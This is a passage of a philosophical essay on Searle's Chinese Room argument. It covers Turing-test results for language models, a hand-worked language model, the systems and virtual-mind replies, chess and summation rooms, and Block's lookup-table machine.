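The tests count against French's claim that no machine could hope to pass without having experienced life as we have, since a program without a body or a childhood can pass, at least in a short conversation with an ordinary judge. The evidence is mixed on his more specific idea that questions about bodily experience would give a machine away. In Finland, judges who looked for signs of physical presence in the world were right no more often than they were wrong, though there were only 14 such exchanges. But Segersven and Henttonen also describe a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a language model was fluent in the slang and facts of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who knows which experiences to ask about might therefore still be able to identify a machine, as French predicted.

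The narrow argument requires only fluent conversation, which is less than any of these tests demands, because a program can converse fluently without passing for a person. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". A model can lose by being too polite or by admitting what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how ChatGPT in 2024 readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", then argued at length that it lacked genuine comprehension. The encyclopedia says a system that does this won't pass the Turing test, but ChatGPT still converses fluently. The program that Damper called science fiction now exists in the form that the narrow argument requires, even if it can't yet pass a test without limits.

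### A language model worked by hand

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Suppose the man in the room has a book containing the 100 billion weights of a model that can converse in Chinese, with instructions in English for using them.

When a question arrives, the man in the room divides it into tokens, the model's units of text, which may be single characters or short strings. A table gives him a list of numbers for each token. He multiplies these by weights from the book, adds up the products as the instructions direct, and uses the results in the next round of multiplication. After many rounds he has a score for every token in the table. He chooses one that scores highly, writes it down, adds it to the text so far, and starts again to find the next.

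If each token takes him roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight, he must carry out 200 billion steps per token. At one step a second, with no breaks, that would take more than 6,000 years. A 20-token question and a 50-token answer would take him about 440,000 years. The weights alone, printed at a thousand numbers to the page, would fill about 200,000 volumes of 500 pages each.

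No man could do this, but only because he is too slow and would die first. The procedure is finite and fully specified, and computers carry it out every day. It is also hard to see how following it would teach him any Chinese. In Searle's original story, the man at least looks at Chinese characters and might notice which ones tend to occur together. Here he does thousands of years of arithmetic between one token and the next, and nothing in the volumes indicates which token has to do with hamburgers.

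### Whether speed matters

Several critics have said that the room is too slow for us to learn anything about computers from it. Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He wrote that a creature, however complex, is not practically intelligent if it can't work out what is changing around it in time to fend for itself. On this view, the man's slowness is a real difference between him and a fast computer running the same program. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing in 1989 that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness.

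The man with the weights is extremely slow. If he is asked whether a restaurant is still open, his answer will come too late to be useful, so Dennett can fairly deny that he, or the room, is intelligent in any practical sense. But Searle's argument is about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if we met extraterrestrials who could process information a thousand times faster than we do, this would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages.

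Dennett measures speed relative to the environment, which makes speed even less likely to be a condition for understanding. Suppose the people outside the room lived as slowly as the man works and were willing to wait 440,000 years for a reply. The room would then be fast enough by Dennett's standard, although every step inside it would be the same as before. Practical intelligence may well depend on the surroundings in this way, but it would be strange if whether anything in the room understood a sentence depended on how long the people outside were willing to wait.

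A speed requirement also causes trouble for strong AI. The first line of the narrow argument covers any system that runs the program, fast or slow. If a system must also run it at a certain speed, then running the program is not enough, which is what Searle set out to show. A defender could limit the claim to systems that run the program fast enough. Searle could then imagine a man who did trillions of sums a second. This man would answer promptly, but he would not learn what the characters mean by doing the same sums faster.

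Maudlin therefore seems to be right about understanding, but this does not answer a more cautious objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker suggests that Searle has slowed computation down until we no longer recognize it as understanding. He borrows a comparison from Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but they oscillate too slowly for us to see.

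Pinker's warning is a good reason to distrust our first impression of a roomful of paper. But Searle's evidence about the man comes from the man himself. However fast he worked, he would find that he doesn't know what the characters mean. The warning has more force against someone who looks at the man, the books and the notes together and finds it obvious that they understand nothing.

### Weights that nobody wrote

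No one writes a language model's weights the way people wrote Searle's rulebook. Programmers write the training procedure and choose the text, and training then adjusts the weights, usually from random starting values, to predict the text better. According to the encyclopedia, the output of Schank's hand-built program could rarely surprise its programmers, whereas a language model can write paragraph after paragraph that its makers did not expect.

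This largely answers French's question about how the rules got into the room. He asked how anyone could explicitly program in the fact that piles of dry leaves make good hiding places. Nobody has to, because people who hid in leaves as children have written about it, and training can pick up the association from their writing. French himself traced our feelings about made-up words to "a lifetime of hearing and using English", which suggests that a large enough body of English might convey many of them. Sensations are harder to convey this way, though people have written about those too.

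If no one wrote the rules, it is also harder to explain the room's answers by the programmers' understanding. That explanation is natural for Searle's original version, where the only understanding behind the answers seems to belong to the programmers, who knew about restaurants and put what they knew into the rules. The people who train a language model on Chinese text need not know any Chinese, so someone who wants to trace the answers back to human understanding must look to the millions of people who wrote the text, none of whom had these questions in mind.

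The change makes no difference to the man, however. He still follows instructions for handling marks on paper without being told what the text is about. He understands the numbers as numbers, but he can multiply them without knowing what they have to do with Chinese. French directed his argument at programs built from explicit symbolic rules, and learned weights may well succeed where those failed. But a digital computer running a trained model is still following a program, and the man can follow it too.

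A defender of strong AI might reply that the man doesn't understand Chinese because he received the weights ready-made and missed the learning. But training is also a computation, so he could do it by hand. He could start with 100 billion random numbers and an immense library of Chinese text, predict a token, measure his error by the rule provided, and alter every number slightly before predicting the next token. By the end he would have produced every weight in the book himself, but he still couldn't read the library. If the training produced an understanding of Chinese, that understanding must belong to something other than the man.

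## From the man's ignorance to the system's

Most of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, however good his rulebook is. They dispute Searle's next step, where he concludes from the man's ignorance that running the program has not given anything in the room an understanding of Chinese.

The step from the man's ignorance to the system's involves neither judges nor a program that people take for a person. It is just as open to doubt for Schank's program. A defender could say that a man working through Schank's rules doesn't understand the story about the burned hamburger, but that the man, the rules and the paper together do. Searle would then have to explain why the whole system doesn't understand it either, and better answers from the program would not help him do that.

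The Turing test could still support an objection to Searle's step from the man's ignorance to the system's. If passing guaranteed understanding, something in the room would have to understand Chinese whenever the man passed, and the step would fail. But Turing claimed only that passing gives good grounds for attributing thought, and other evidence can outweigh those grounds. The objection therefore depends on whether the man's ignorance is such evidence.

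### Memorizing the room

The systems reply came from Berkeley, where Searle taught. It holds that the man, who has a ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and stores of Chinese symbols, is only part of a system, and that the whole system is what understands. Georges Rey compared him to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out the instructions. Nobody expects that component to understand anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden pointed out that the man is a conscious agent and a processor is not. We follow the story from his point of view, so it isn't surprising that we overlook the larger system.

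Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He could then work outdoors, with the whole system inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either, since it would be just a part of him. Nobody could memorize 200,000 volumes of weights, but this is again a human limit rather than a feature of the program.

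Searle was "somewhat embarrassed" to give even this answer, because he found it so implausible that a person who didn't understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with bits of paper. But his answer is also an argument, which the encyclopedia compares to a later one about Otto, a man who has lost his memory and writes what he needs in notebooks. Some philosophers think the notebooks restore his ability to remember. If an ability can survive when information moves from a head to a notebook, it should also survive when information moves from a notebook to a head. So if the man and his books together understood Chinese, he should understand it once he has memorized the books.

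Memorizing the system also reverses the direction of the inference. In the room, the man is part of the system, and Searle argues that the whole lacks what the part lacks. Once the man memorizes the system, it becomes part of him, and Searle argues that the part lacks what the whole lacks. Neither form of inference is reliable. A man can weigh 80 kilos though his liver doesn't, and his legs may be strong enough to carry a piano though he is too clumsy to carry one.

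Jack Copeland gave a better example in a 2002 paper that the encyclopedia describes. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics, so that we can catch cricket balls, but the person catching the ball may not know what a tensor is. Copeland argued that something inside the man might similarly understand Chinese even though the man does not.

Searle could reply that the part of the brain that helps with cricket balls doesn't understand tensors either, just as an automatic door doesn't understand when to open. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the cricketer's ignorance of mathematics. Searle would likewise need a reason other than the man's own ignorance of Chinese to deny that anything inside him understands it.

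### Two people in one head

Searle had considered a version of this idea. Some defenders of the systems reply told him that the man who memorized everything would contain two subsystems, one that understood English and another that understood Chinese. Searle answered that the two were not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem was part of the English one, since the man follows rules in English.

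This accurately describes what the man knows while he does the work. The dispute is over whether it also describes what the Chinese subsystem knows. Anyone who asked in Chinese what a hamburger was would get a sensible answer, with no mention of squiggles. Searle can fairly say that such an answer doesn't prove understanding, but he can't learn what the subsystem knows by asking the man.

The philosopher David Cole argued in 1984 that the man would not become the system by memorizing it, and Ned Block made a similar argument in 1998. Both compared the result to multiple personality, with one person who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese in the same head. The English speaker would sincerely say that he understood no Chinese whether or not the other person existed, so we can't tell from his report whether there is a second person who does.

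The philosopher John Haugeland argued that Searle misapplied his own method of imagining that a theory is true of his own mind. According to Haugeland, Searle instead asked what it would be like to consciously carry out the operations that make up another mind. Haugeland held that the man implements that other mind, so his own failure to understand is irrelevant to whether it understands.

The computer scientist Donald Perlis made the same point in an e-mail debate, which Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. Computers work at several levels. A programmer's code runs through simpler instructions, which run through simpler ones still. Perlis suggested that the man's brain produces his mind, and that his mind, by working through the rules, produces another mind at a higher level. He thought Searle had put his own mind at the low level and then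 assumed, without argument, that there couldn't be another above it.

Patrick Hayes, also a computer scientist, objected more radically that the man wasn't running the program at all. When a rule reaches a computer's processor, it puts the processor into a state that causes the right changes. The processor doesn't read the rule and decide to obey it. But the man reads each rule, wonders what it is for, and can take a break. Hayes thought he was therefore only simulating a run of the program, like a programmer who traces a few steps on paper to find an error.

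Hayes allowed that the man might learn the rules so thoroughly that they ran automatically. But he then expected something to take over most of the man's body whenever anyone spoke to him in Chinese, since it would need his ears, jaw and attention. Hayes proposed interrupting in English to suggest going for coffee. He asked whether the man would agree and abandon the question he was working on, or whether a Chinese speaker would ask what those strange noises were. He also wondered whether the man's hand would go down to check, without him knowing why, if someone asked in Chinese what was in his left trouser pocket.

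If Hayes is right, the man is not an example of what strong AI describes, so his ignorance is irrelevant. But Hayes's reason isn't convincing. Perlis replied that an ordinary computer can also put one program aside to work on something else, and people can interrupt it by pressing a key, yet we don't conclude that the program was never running. Block saw no reason to deny that a system using a mind to run a program is really running it. Hayes's restriction would also exclude Turing's human computers, whose work was the model for the digital computer. It is safer for critics to accept that the man runs the program and ask what else might understand Chinese.

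### Answers in Chinese and in Korean

According to the virtual mind reply, running a program may create a mind distinct from both the man and the system of man, rules and paper, and this mind is the best candidate for what understands Chinese. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with video games. A game might have a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who knows only English. The console that runs the game produces both characters without being either of them.

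Cole developed the reply by imagining more of the conversation. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would have to answer personal questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be true of the man in the room. They would not express his memories or opinions, and his personality would not affect them, apart from his willingness to work hard. Cole argued that if any person is giving these answers, it isn't the man.

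This explains why the mind would not be the man's, but the whole system might still understand. In 1991 Cole argued against that too. Suppose a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Its Chinese answers might seem to come from someone who grew up in Chengdu, dislikes hamburgers and knows no Korean, and its Korean answers from someone who grew up in Busan, eats a hamburger every week and knows no Chinese. If a single mind were responsible for both, it would have to know Korean and not know it. So if there are any minds here, there seem to be two.

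But there is only one man and only one system. Two different minds can't both be identical to the same thing, and there is no reason to identify one rather than the other with the system. Cole concluded that neither is identical to it, and inferred that minds in general are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them. The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar view of the room in 1996, describing it as two mental systems in the same physical space, one of them the man's.

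A supporter of the systems reply could respond that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and that a system might understand both languages through parts that do not share information. The system would then know Korean in one part and not in another, which is odd but not contradictory. Cole's description is more natural when the memories and opinions differ completely, but the case does not prove it correct.

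Cole's argument is also conditional: if running the program creates understanding, the one who understands is somebody other than the man. It gives no reason to think that the program does create understanding, but it doesn't need to as an objection to Searle. Searle's evidence is that he wouldn't understand Chinese in the room, and that evidence would be the same whether or not the program had created another mind. Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility" of separate minds coexisting in this way.

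### Without the conversation

We can tell Cole's two speakers apart only by their answers, which are the only evidence of the childhood in Chengdu or the dislike of hamburgers. His case therefore relies on conversation as much as Turing's game does, even though the step he criticizes does not use conversation.

Suppose the program still receives questions in Chinese and Korean but never produces any output. It builds one set of records from the Chinese questions and another from the Korean. The two sets contradict each other, and neither set affects how the program uses the other. A functionalist might say there are still two minds, because each set of records has the causal role of one person's memories and beliefs. After all, people who can't speak or move may understand everything they hear.

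The records are numbers, so someone has to explain why they amount to a belief about hamburgers. In the original case, the conversation gave a reason to interpret them this way, because the answers made sense as those of a person with a past. Without the conversation, a defender needs a theory of what makes an internal state a belief, and computationalism is one such theory. A computationalist can use it to describe the silent program as containing two minds, but can't then count that description as evidence for computationalism.

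Searle said in 1980 that the only motive for the systems reply is that the man has a program and can pass the Turing test. This is fair to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the encyclopedia, Kurzweil thinks that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it, and that Searle contradicts himself by saying that the machine speaks Chinese without understanding it. If passing the test showed nothing, Kurzweil would have no reason for his view.

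It is much less fair to Rey or Chalmers, who care about how the program is organized. Searle does mention the program, both in that remark and just before it, where he lists the grounds for the reply as the right input, the right output, and a program that connects them. But for a functionalist like Rey, the program is the main reason to attribute a mind, and the conversation is a sign that the program is the right one.

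Searle also argued that these grounds would make minds far too common. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If an input, an output and a program were enough for understanding, he saw no principled way to deny understanding to his stomach, heart and liver. Replying that the stomach takes in food rather than information wouldn't help, because the Chinese isn't information to the man in the room either. In both cases, Searle thought, the information exists only for someone who interprets it.

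The Turing test gives Searle's opponents an easy answer to this, since a stomach can't hold a conversation. Stevan Harnad, who takes Searle's side, says in Hayes and colleagues that a stone or a thermostat couldn't be interpreted as writing coherent letters to a pen pal, whereas a program that passed the test could. Functionalists who give up the test need another reason to say that the stomach runs the wrong program, so at this point in the argument losing the test weakens their position more than Searle's.

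The loss matters only if they want to show that something in the room does understand Chinese. Perlis wanted to show less, and he accepted that nobody had proved computationalism and that it might well be implausible. But Searle claimed to have refuted it, so he had to rule out a virtual mind. Perlis didn't need evidence that such a mind existed to point out that Searle hadn't ruled it out.

### How implausible is a second mind?

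Harnad replied that Perlis had misunderstood what kind of argument the Chinese Room was. A thought experiment, he said, shows that a plausible theory has implausible consequences, which count against the theory, but it can't be a proof. Harnad conceded that it was logically possible for the man to come to understand Chinese by running the program, or for a second mind to form inside him without his knowledge. But he said that we also can't prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese, and we are right to think that it doesn't.

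Perlis objected that computationalists already believe the supposedly implausible consequence, that running the program produces a mind at a higher level. Anyone who finds this implausible disbelieved the theory from the start. Perlis also thought the man was a distraction, because Searle could have got the same result by pointing to a computer and saying that nothing in it understood Chinese.

Harnad had a good answer to that last point in his periscope argument. The man, unlike a computer, can tell us that he doesn't understand. Harnad thought that if we insist on a virtual understanding whatever the man says, we abandon the distinction between really having a property and being interpretable as having it. He asked whether we should also abandon the distinction between real and simulated fires.

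The man can still report only on his own mind, though. Harnad's comparison with fire also assumes that understanding is like burning, which a simulation doesn't reproduce, and computationalists reject that assumption. But it is still fair to ask for some reason to believe in the second mind, beyond the fact that we can interpret the answers as if there were one.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who doesn't believe that computation can account for consciousness, made a similar appeal to plausibility in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he imagined the room enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He found it very implausible that a "disembodied 'understanding'" could accompany the work without affecting the consciousness of the person doing it. But if a second mind did exist, the workers would have no obvious reason to feel it. The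 scene may seem strange mainly because we have difficulty imagining minds made of unfamiliar parts, as Pinker warned about speed.

Harnad's version is easier to defend than Searle's, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If the step from the man's ignorance to the system's rests on a judgement of plausibility, the room gives us a reason to doubt strong AI but does not refute it. People who already found virtual minds plausible will also find this reason much less persuasive.

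### What "possible" means in the argument

Some philosophers have looked for the gap by writing the argument out in the logic of possibility and necessity. In his 2006 paper, Robert Damper used a scheme that the philosopher Roy Sorensen had designed for thought experiments that aim to refute a theory. Such an experiment yields five statements that can't all be true. For the memorized room, they might be:

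1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, then necessarily, running the right program produces an understanding of Chinese.
3. If that were so, and a man who knew no Chinese ran the program in his head, he would either come to understand Chinese or contain an understanding of it that he knew nothing about.
4. Neither of those things could happen.
5. A man who knew no Chinese could run the program in his head.

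Searle rejects the first statement and keeps the rest. French would reject the fifth because he thinks no such program could exist, and Hayes would reject it because he thinks the man wouldn't be running the program. The systems and virtual mind replies reject the fourth. Damper used the scheme to sort objections in this way, and he stressed that much depends on what kind of possibility words such as "could" express. None of the five statements mentions the Turing test, although someone could read it into the words "right program".

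Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, isolated the step in another way. He began with six statements about the man, including that he knows no Chinese, that he follows rules in English, and that his skill with Chinese symbols is indistinguishable from a competent speaker's. Searle needs the premise that if all six could be true together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer split this premise into two claims. He accepted the first, that if the six could be true together, the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. He attacked the second, that if the man lacks those states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

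The man's fluent performance is one of the six statements, but the half that Shaffer attacked doesn't refer to it. That half makes a claim about all syntax based on what one man lacks. Shaffer said that Searle had given no real argument for this claim and had simply treated it as a logical truth. He also criticized the usual systems replies. They say that the room understands Chinese because its operations match those of a Chinese speaker, but this assumes that such operations are enough for understanding, which is the question in dispute.

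Shaffer offered a "modalized" version of the systems reply. He imagined a world exactly like ours except that, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbols and rules, as liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. In that world, the man in the room might understand nothing even though such a syntax would produce understanding. Since this involves no contradiction, Shaffer concluded that the man's ignorance doesn't show that syntax is insufficient for meaning. Searle's critics would then need to claim only that syntax could be sufficient for meaning, not that anything in the room understands Chinese. Shaffer added that his imagined world may be the actual one.

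Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the modal scope of one of the main premises, and that Searle's argument does not contain the error. The scope of a word such as "possibly" is how much of the sentence it governs. The claim that syntax possibly produces meaning is true if even one possible world has the right law. But if strong AI is the claim that the right program produces understanding in every possible world, then a single world in which the program runs and nothing understands makes it false.

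On that reading, Shaffer's world is little help to strong AI. Understanding there depends partly on a law of nature, and without that law the same program might produce none. Searle could accept all this and still say that a program is not enough by itself. To show that, however, he would need a case in which the program runs and nothing understands. The room is such a case only if the man's ignorance extends to everything else in it, so Shaffer was still right that the step from the man's ignorance to the system's needs an argument.

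### An experiment with letters

If minds emerge from rule-following only under certain laws of nature, one might look for signs of them in people who follow rules. In 2005 Christian Kaernbach reported an experimental test of the virtual mind reply. He had people learn the rules of a finite field, a number system in which sums and products always stay within a limited set. The participants saw letters instead of numbers, so they had no indication that the task was arithmetic. They worked first from a table of rules and later from memory, as Searle's man does when he leaves the room.

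The participants mastered the rules but did not report any knowledge of what the letters meant. Kaernbach then compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a group who had been told what the letters meant. If something in the uninformed participants was tacitly treating the letters as numbers, it might affect which problems took them longer. The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach could explain the similarity by the demands on memory and by the way one response prepares a person for the next, neither of which requires any grasp of arithmetic. He found no evidence of hidden knowledge of what the task meant.

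This supports Searle's claim about the man, which few people doubted. It provides much less evidence about a virtual mind. A small set of rules for letters is nothing like a program that a computationalist would expect to produce one, and a mind separate from the participants might not affect their reaction times. Still, the experiment needed no judge or conversation. Its participants carried out a calculation correctly without knowing that they were doing so, and Searle's question about understanding could apply to them just as it does to the man with the Chinese symbols.

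## Rooms that play chess or add numbers

Several writers have kept Searle's room but given the man a game of chess or a sum instead of a conversation. He succeeds by winning or by adding correctly, whatever observers believe about him, so he doesn't have to pass for anybody. Searle's argument allows for this. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he said he would show how a person could run a program "and still not have the relevant intentionality", without mentioning a conversation or a test.

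### The chess room

In 1948 Turing already had most of what a chess room needs. The person operating his paper machine for chess didn't have to know the game, or even that the work involved one, since the moves were strings such as "N–QB7". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man in a room who has never heard of chess follows Turing's instructions and slips notes under the door. The people outside make his moves on a board and send back their own. Anyone who saw only the board might think there was a chess player in the room. In 1980 Roland Puccetti titled his commentary on Searle's paper *The Chess Room* and described it in the subtitle as further "demythologizing" of strong AI.

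Searle described his own chess room in 1999, two years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *I Married a Computer*, a review for The New York Review of Books, he criticized a book in which Ray Kurzweil had discussed the match. Searle imagined a man who can't play chess, alone in a locked room with a rulebook. The man receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks up what to do, and sends out more symbols. He doesn't know that the symbols represent positions on a chessboard, but if the rulebook is good enough, he wins. The people outside say that he understands chess because he wins. Searle says they are wrong, and that if the man doesn't understand chess from running the program, no computer understands it just by running the program either.

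People outside the room still misjudge the man, but the program's success no longer depends on their mistake. He would win just as many games if they knew what he was doing.

The chess room has another advantage over the Chinese room of that time. Its program existed, so nobody could tell Searle that a winning rulebook was science fiction. As Searle described it, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and followed possible moves and countermoves to about twelve levels. It scored each final position using some 8,000 factors, such as the mobility of the pieces, then worked back to find the move that led to the best score. A man examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to match three minutes of this. When Kurzweil raised a similar difficulty about the Chinese room in a letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle answered that he had never supposed a man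 could really carry out the billions of steps. His point was that billions of steps of symbol manipulation would not produce meaning.

Another objection in Kurzweil's letter works only for conversation. He wrote that a competent questioner would soon unmask anything that didn't really understand human language. A chess opponent can't unmask the man that way, because the opponent can only make another move, and Deep Blue had answered moves well enough to beat Kasparov. Kurzweil also said that the man was only the central processing unit, a small part of the system, and this point applies equally to chess and Chinese.

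Kurzweil also accused Searle of arguing in a circle. He read the chess passage as saying that the man understands nothing of chess because "he is just a computer", and Searle then concluded that computers don't understand. Searle replied that he was relying on the plain fact that he doesn't understand Chinese, and on the claim that carrying out a program wouldn't change this. That is a fair defence of the original story, but it is less clear that the man doesn't understand chess, since it isn't obvious what someone who wins at chess must know to understand it.

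The chess room also damages strong AI less than Searle's review might suggest. Kurzweil wrote that he discussed Deep Blue mainly to contrast its approach with the human one, which he thinks relies on subtle patterns and millions of simultaneous processes. Searle quoted a passage from the book in which Kurzweil said that one could describe Deep Blue as thinking through the implications of each move. But a defender of strong AI can reject Deep Blue as the wrong program and insist on one that plays as Kasparov does. Searle then has to return to his claim about all programs, as he did with Schank's.

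### Knowing that it is chess

Searle wrote that Kasparov was "quite literally, playing chess", since he was looking at the board, studying the position and trying to work out his next move. Nothing like this happened in Deep Blue. On that view, the man in the chess room isn't playing either. Playing a game normally involves trying to win it, but the man is only trying to follow the book and can't try to win a game he has never heard of.

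On the other hand, his moves are legal, his opponents have to respond to them, and he wins. People readily say that computers play chess, and they don't seem to be extending a human word to a tool, as they are when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. A critic of Searle could accept that the man plays chess without knowing it, and so could a supporter, because the argument is about understanding.

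Searle's better reason for denying understanding is that the symbols could have stood for something else. He wrote that Deep Blue's symbols could just as well represent baseball plays, dance steps, numbers or nothing at all. He had made the same point in reverse in 1990, when he imagined the man in the Chinese room getting bored and deciding to treat the characters as chess moves.

The argument works better for Chinese than for chess. Anything that moves as a knight moves can be a knight, so players who have lost one can use a bottle top. If two dancers agreed on steps that corresponded exactly to the legal moves, with the same conditions for winning, it would be natural to say that they were playing chess. Someone who knows the rules of chess knows most, and possibly all, of what a player needs to know about a knight, but someone could know the rules for handling the word "hamburger" without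 knowing that a hamburger is food.

Someone who learned all the rules of chess in strange symbols might well know chess under another name, but Searle's man hasn't learned them. A book for choosing good moves need not explain which moves are legal or what counts as winning, so he could follow it for years without being able to say why one of his notes was better than another. It would be harder to argue that a man didn't understand chess if his book set out the rules in unfamiliar notation and then told him how to plan.

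A blogger, writing on ImperialViolet (2002), suggested that the man might learn chess by himself. After enough games his brain would begin to recognize patterns and remember results, so he would stop repeating the same calculations, and the blogger asked at what point he would really be playing chess. The question is reasonable, because chess is small and regular enough for an attentive man to work out much of it from the symbols alone. But whatever he worked out would come from his own curiosity as well as from the program. Searle claims only that the program doesn't guarantee understanding, and that claim holds if a less curious man could run the program and learn nothing.

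### A sentence of Portuguese

A much earlier story involves language but also has no judge. In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, under the name Dneprov, published *The Game*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the forerunners of Searle's argument. In it, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium acting as the parts of a computer. Each receives binary numbers from someone nearby, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, their own language. The protagonist concludes that even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking is not thinking itself.

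The students don't deceive anyone, and their translation is either correct or incorrect. Because the task is translation, the story is also clearly about meaning, which is harder to claim for a chess game. Apart from the lack of deception, the story comes very close to what Searle wanted.

The stadium argument is weaker than Searle's because no single student runs the whole program. Searle's man does every step himself, so when he reports that he understands nothing, he has at least been through the whole process. Each student sees only a few numbers, and nobody who thought that the stadium understood Portuguese would expect one student in 1,400 to notice. Kurzweil made much the same point in his letter, saying that he understands English but none of his neurons do.

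This is easy to repair by having one student do all 1,400 jobs in turn, which would take at most 5,600 hours, or 700 eight-hour days. He would end up with a correct Russian translation of the sentence and still wouldn't know any Portuguese. The result would be Searle's room with a translation in place of the conversation, and it would raise the same dispute about whether anything other than the student had understood.

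### Twenty numbers on a sheet of paper

Searle claimed that the man in the room could memorize the rulebook and still understand no Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replied that this depends on the book. Suppose it contained a dictionary, a grammar, plenty of examples, and instructions to translate each question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Anyone who memorized that book would learn Chinese. Searle needs a book that lets the man produce the right answers without teaching him Chinese, and Levesque argued that no such book exists. With arithmetic, it is possible to examine what the rulebook would contain.

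He admitted that nobody could show this directly, because nobody knew what a complete rulebook for Chinese would look like. He therefore moved to a "Summation Room", where a person who can't add receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to send back the total.

To let the person add two two-digit numbers, the book could contain a table of all the possible sums, which would have 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. Or it could tell him to add column by column, using a table that gives the result for any two digits, with or without a carried 1. That table needs only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries and, unlike the first, works for numbers of any length.

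In Levesque's task, each of the twenty numbers can take 10¹⁰ values, so a table of all the sums needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque allowed the universe 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, more than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰, but even then every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ answers. A partial table wouldn't help. If it held 10²⁰ answers, about the most anyone could build at the time, the chance that it covered a random list would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

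His alternative is short enough to be a pamphlet. It has a table of 100 entries for adding two digits, and the person handles a carry by looking it up as another digit. To add 8 to 57, he looks up 8 and 7 and finds 15. He keeps the 5, looks up the 1 with the 5 from the tens place of 57, and finds 06, which gives him 65. He repeats this down a column of twenty digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest into the next column to the left, and starts again. The whole sheet takes 600 lookups. At five seconds each, he would finish in 50 minutes, so he could do the job, unlike the man with the language model's weights.

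Levesque concluded that anyone who memorized the pamphlet would really be adding, while someone who could somehow memorize the giant table would not. He also considered a book between the two, with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers and a short method for combining them. He counted this as addition too, because it treats each ten-digit number as a single digit, much as people could add two columns at a time if they had learned a 100-by-100 table. To Levesque, the size of the table matters little as long as the method extends to longer lists and longer numbers with hardly any change. By the same standard, a person who had memorized only the sums of pairs of ten-digit numbers would not know how to add, because he would not have learned what to do with a third number.

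Levesque thought that even a cleverer book couldn't get the totals by a method other than addition. If the answers can't be stored, the person has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and Levesque would count any general procedure that does this as addition, however strange it looks. He compared it to a method of multiplication from 1962 that works quite differently from the one children learn, and is far quicker for long numbers, but is still multiplication. This is sensible, but it settles the question partly by definition, since no book could get the sums without adding if every general method for getting them counts as adding. Whether the person who follows the method thereby knows something is a separate question.

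### Tables that exist and tables that can't

Ned Block deliberately gave the machine he described in 1981 an impossibly large table, which stores a suitable response for every possible conversation up to some fixed length. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and gives the response stored there. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but hardly anyone wants to say that it understands what it is talking about.

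Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates that a lookup table for conversations of only 100 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Levesque considers this size a decisive objection to such machines, and complains that philosophers say "sufficiently large" when they mean impossibly large.

How much it matters that Block's machine is impossible depends on whom he is arguing with. A behaviourist who says that intelligence is nothing more than the right actual and potential behaviour is making a claim about what intelligence is, so even an imaginary machine can be a counterexample. Turing, however, treated success in his game only as evidence of intelligence. If no machine in our universe can succeed by looking up its answers, Block's machine gives us no reason to doubt the intelligence of one that does succeed.

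Maarten van Emden and André Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, use this point against Searle. They treat his rulebook as a library with a response for every message, observe that nobody could build it, and conclude that the Chinese room is irrelevant to Turing's test. But Searle never said that the book was a list of answers, and neither Schank's program nor a language model works that way. Showing that the book can't be a lookup table doesn't rule out any of the kinds of program that people have actually written.

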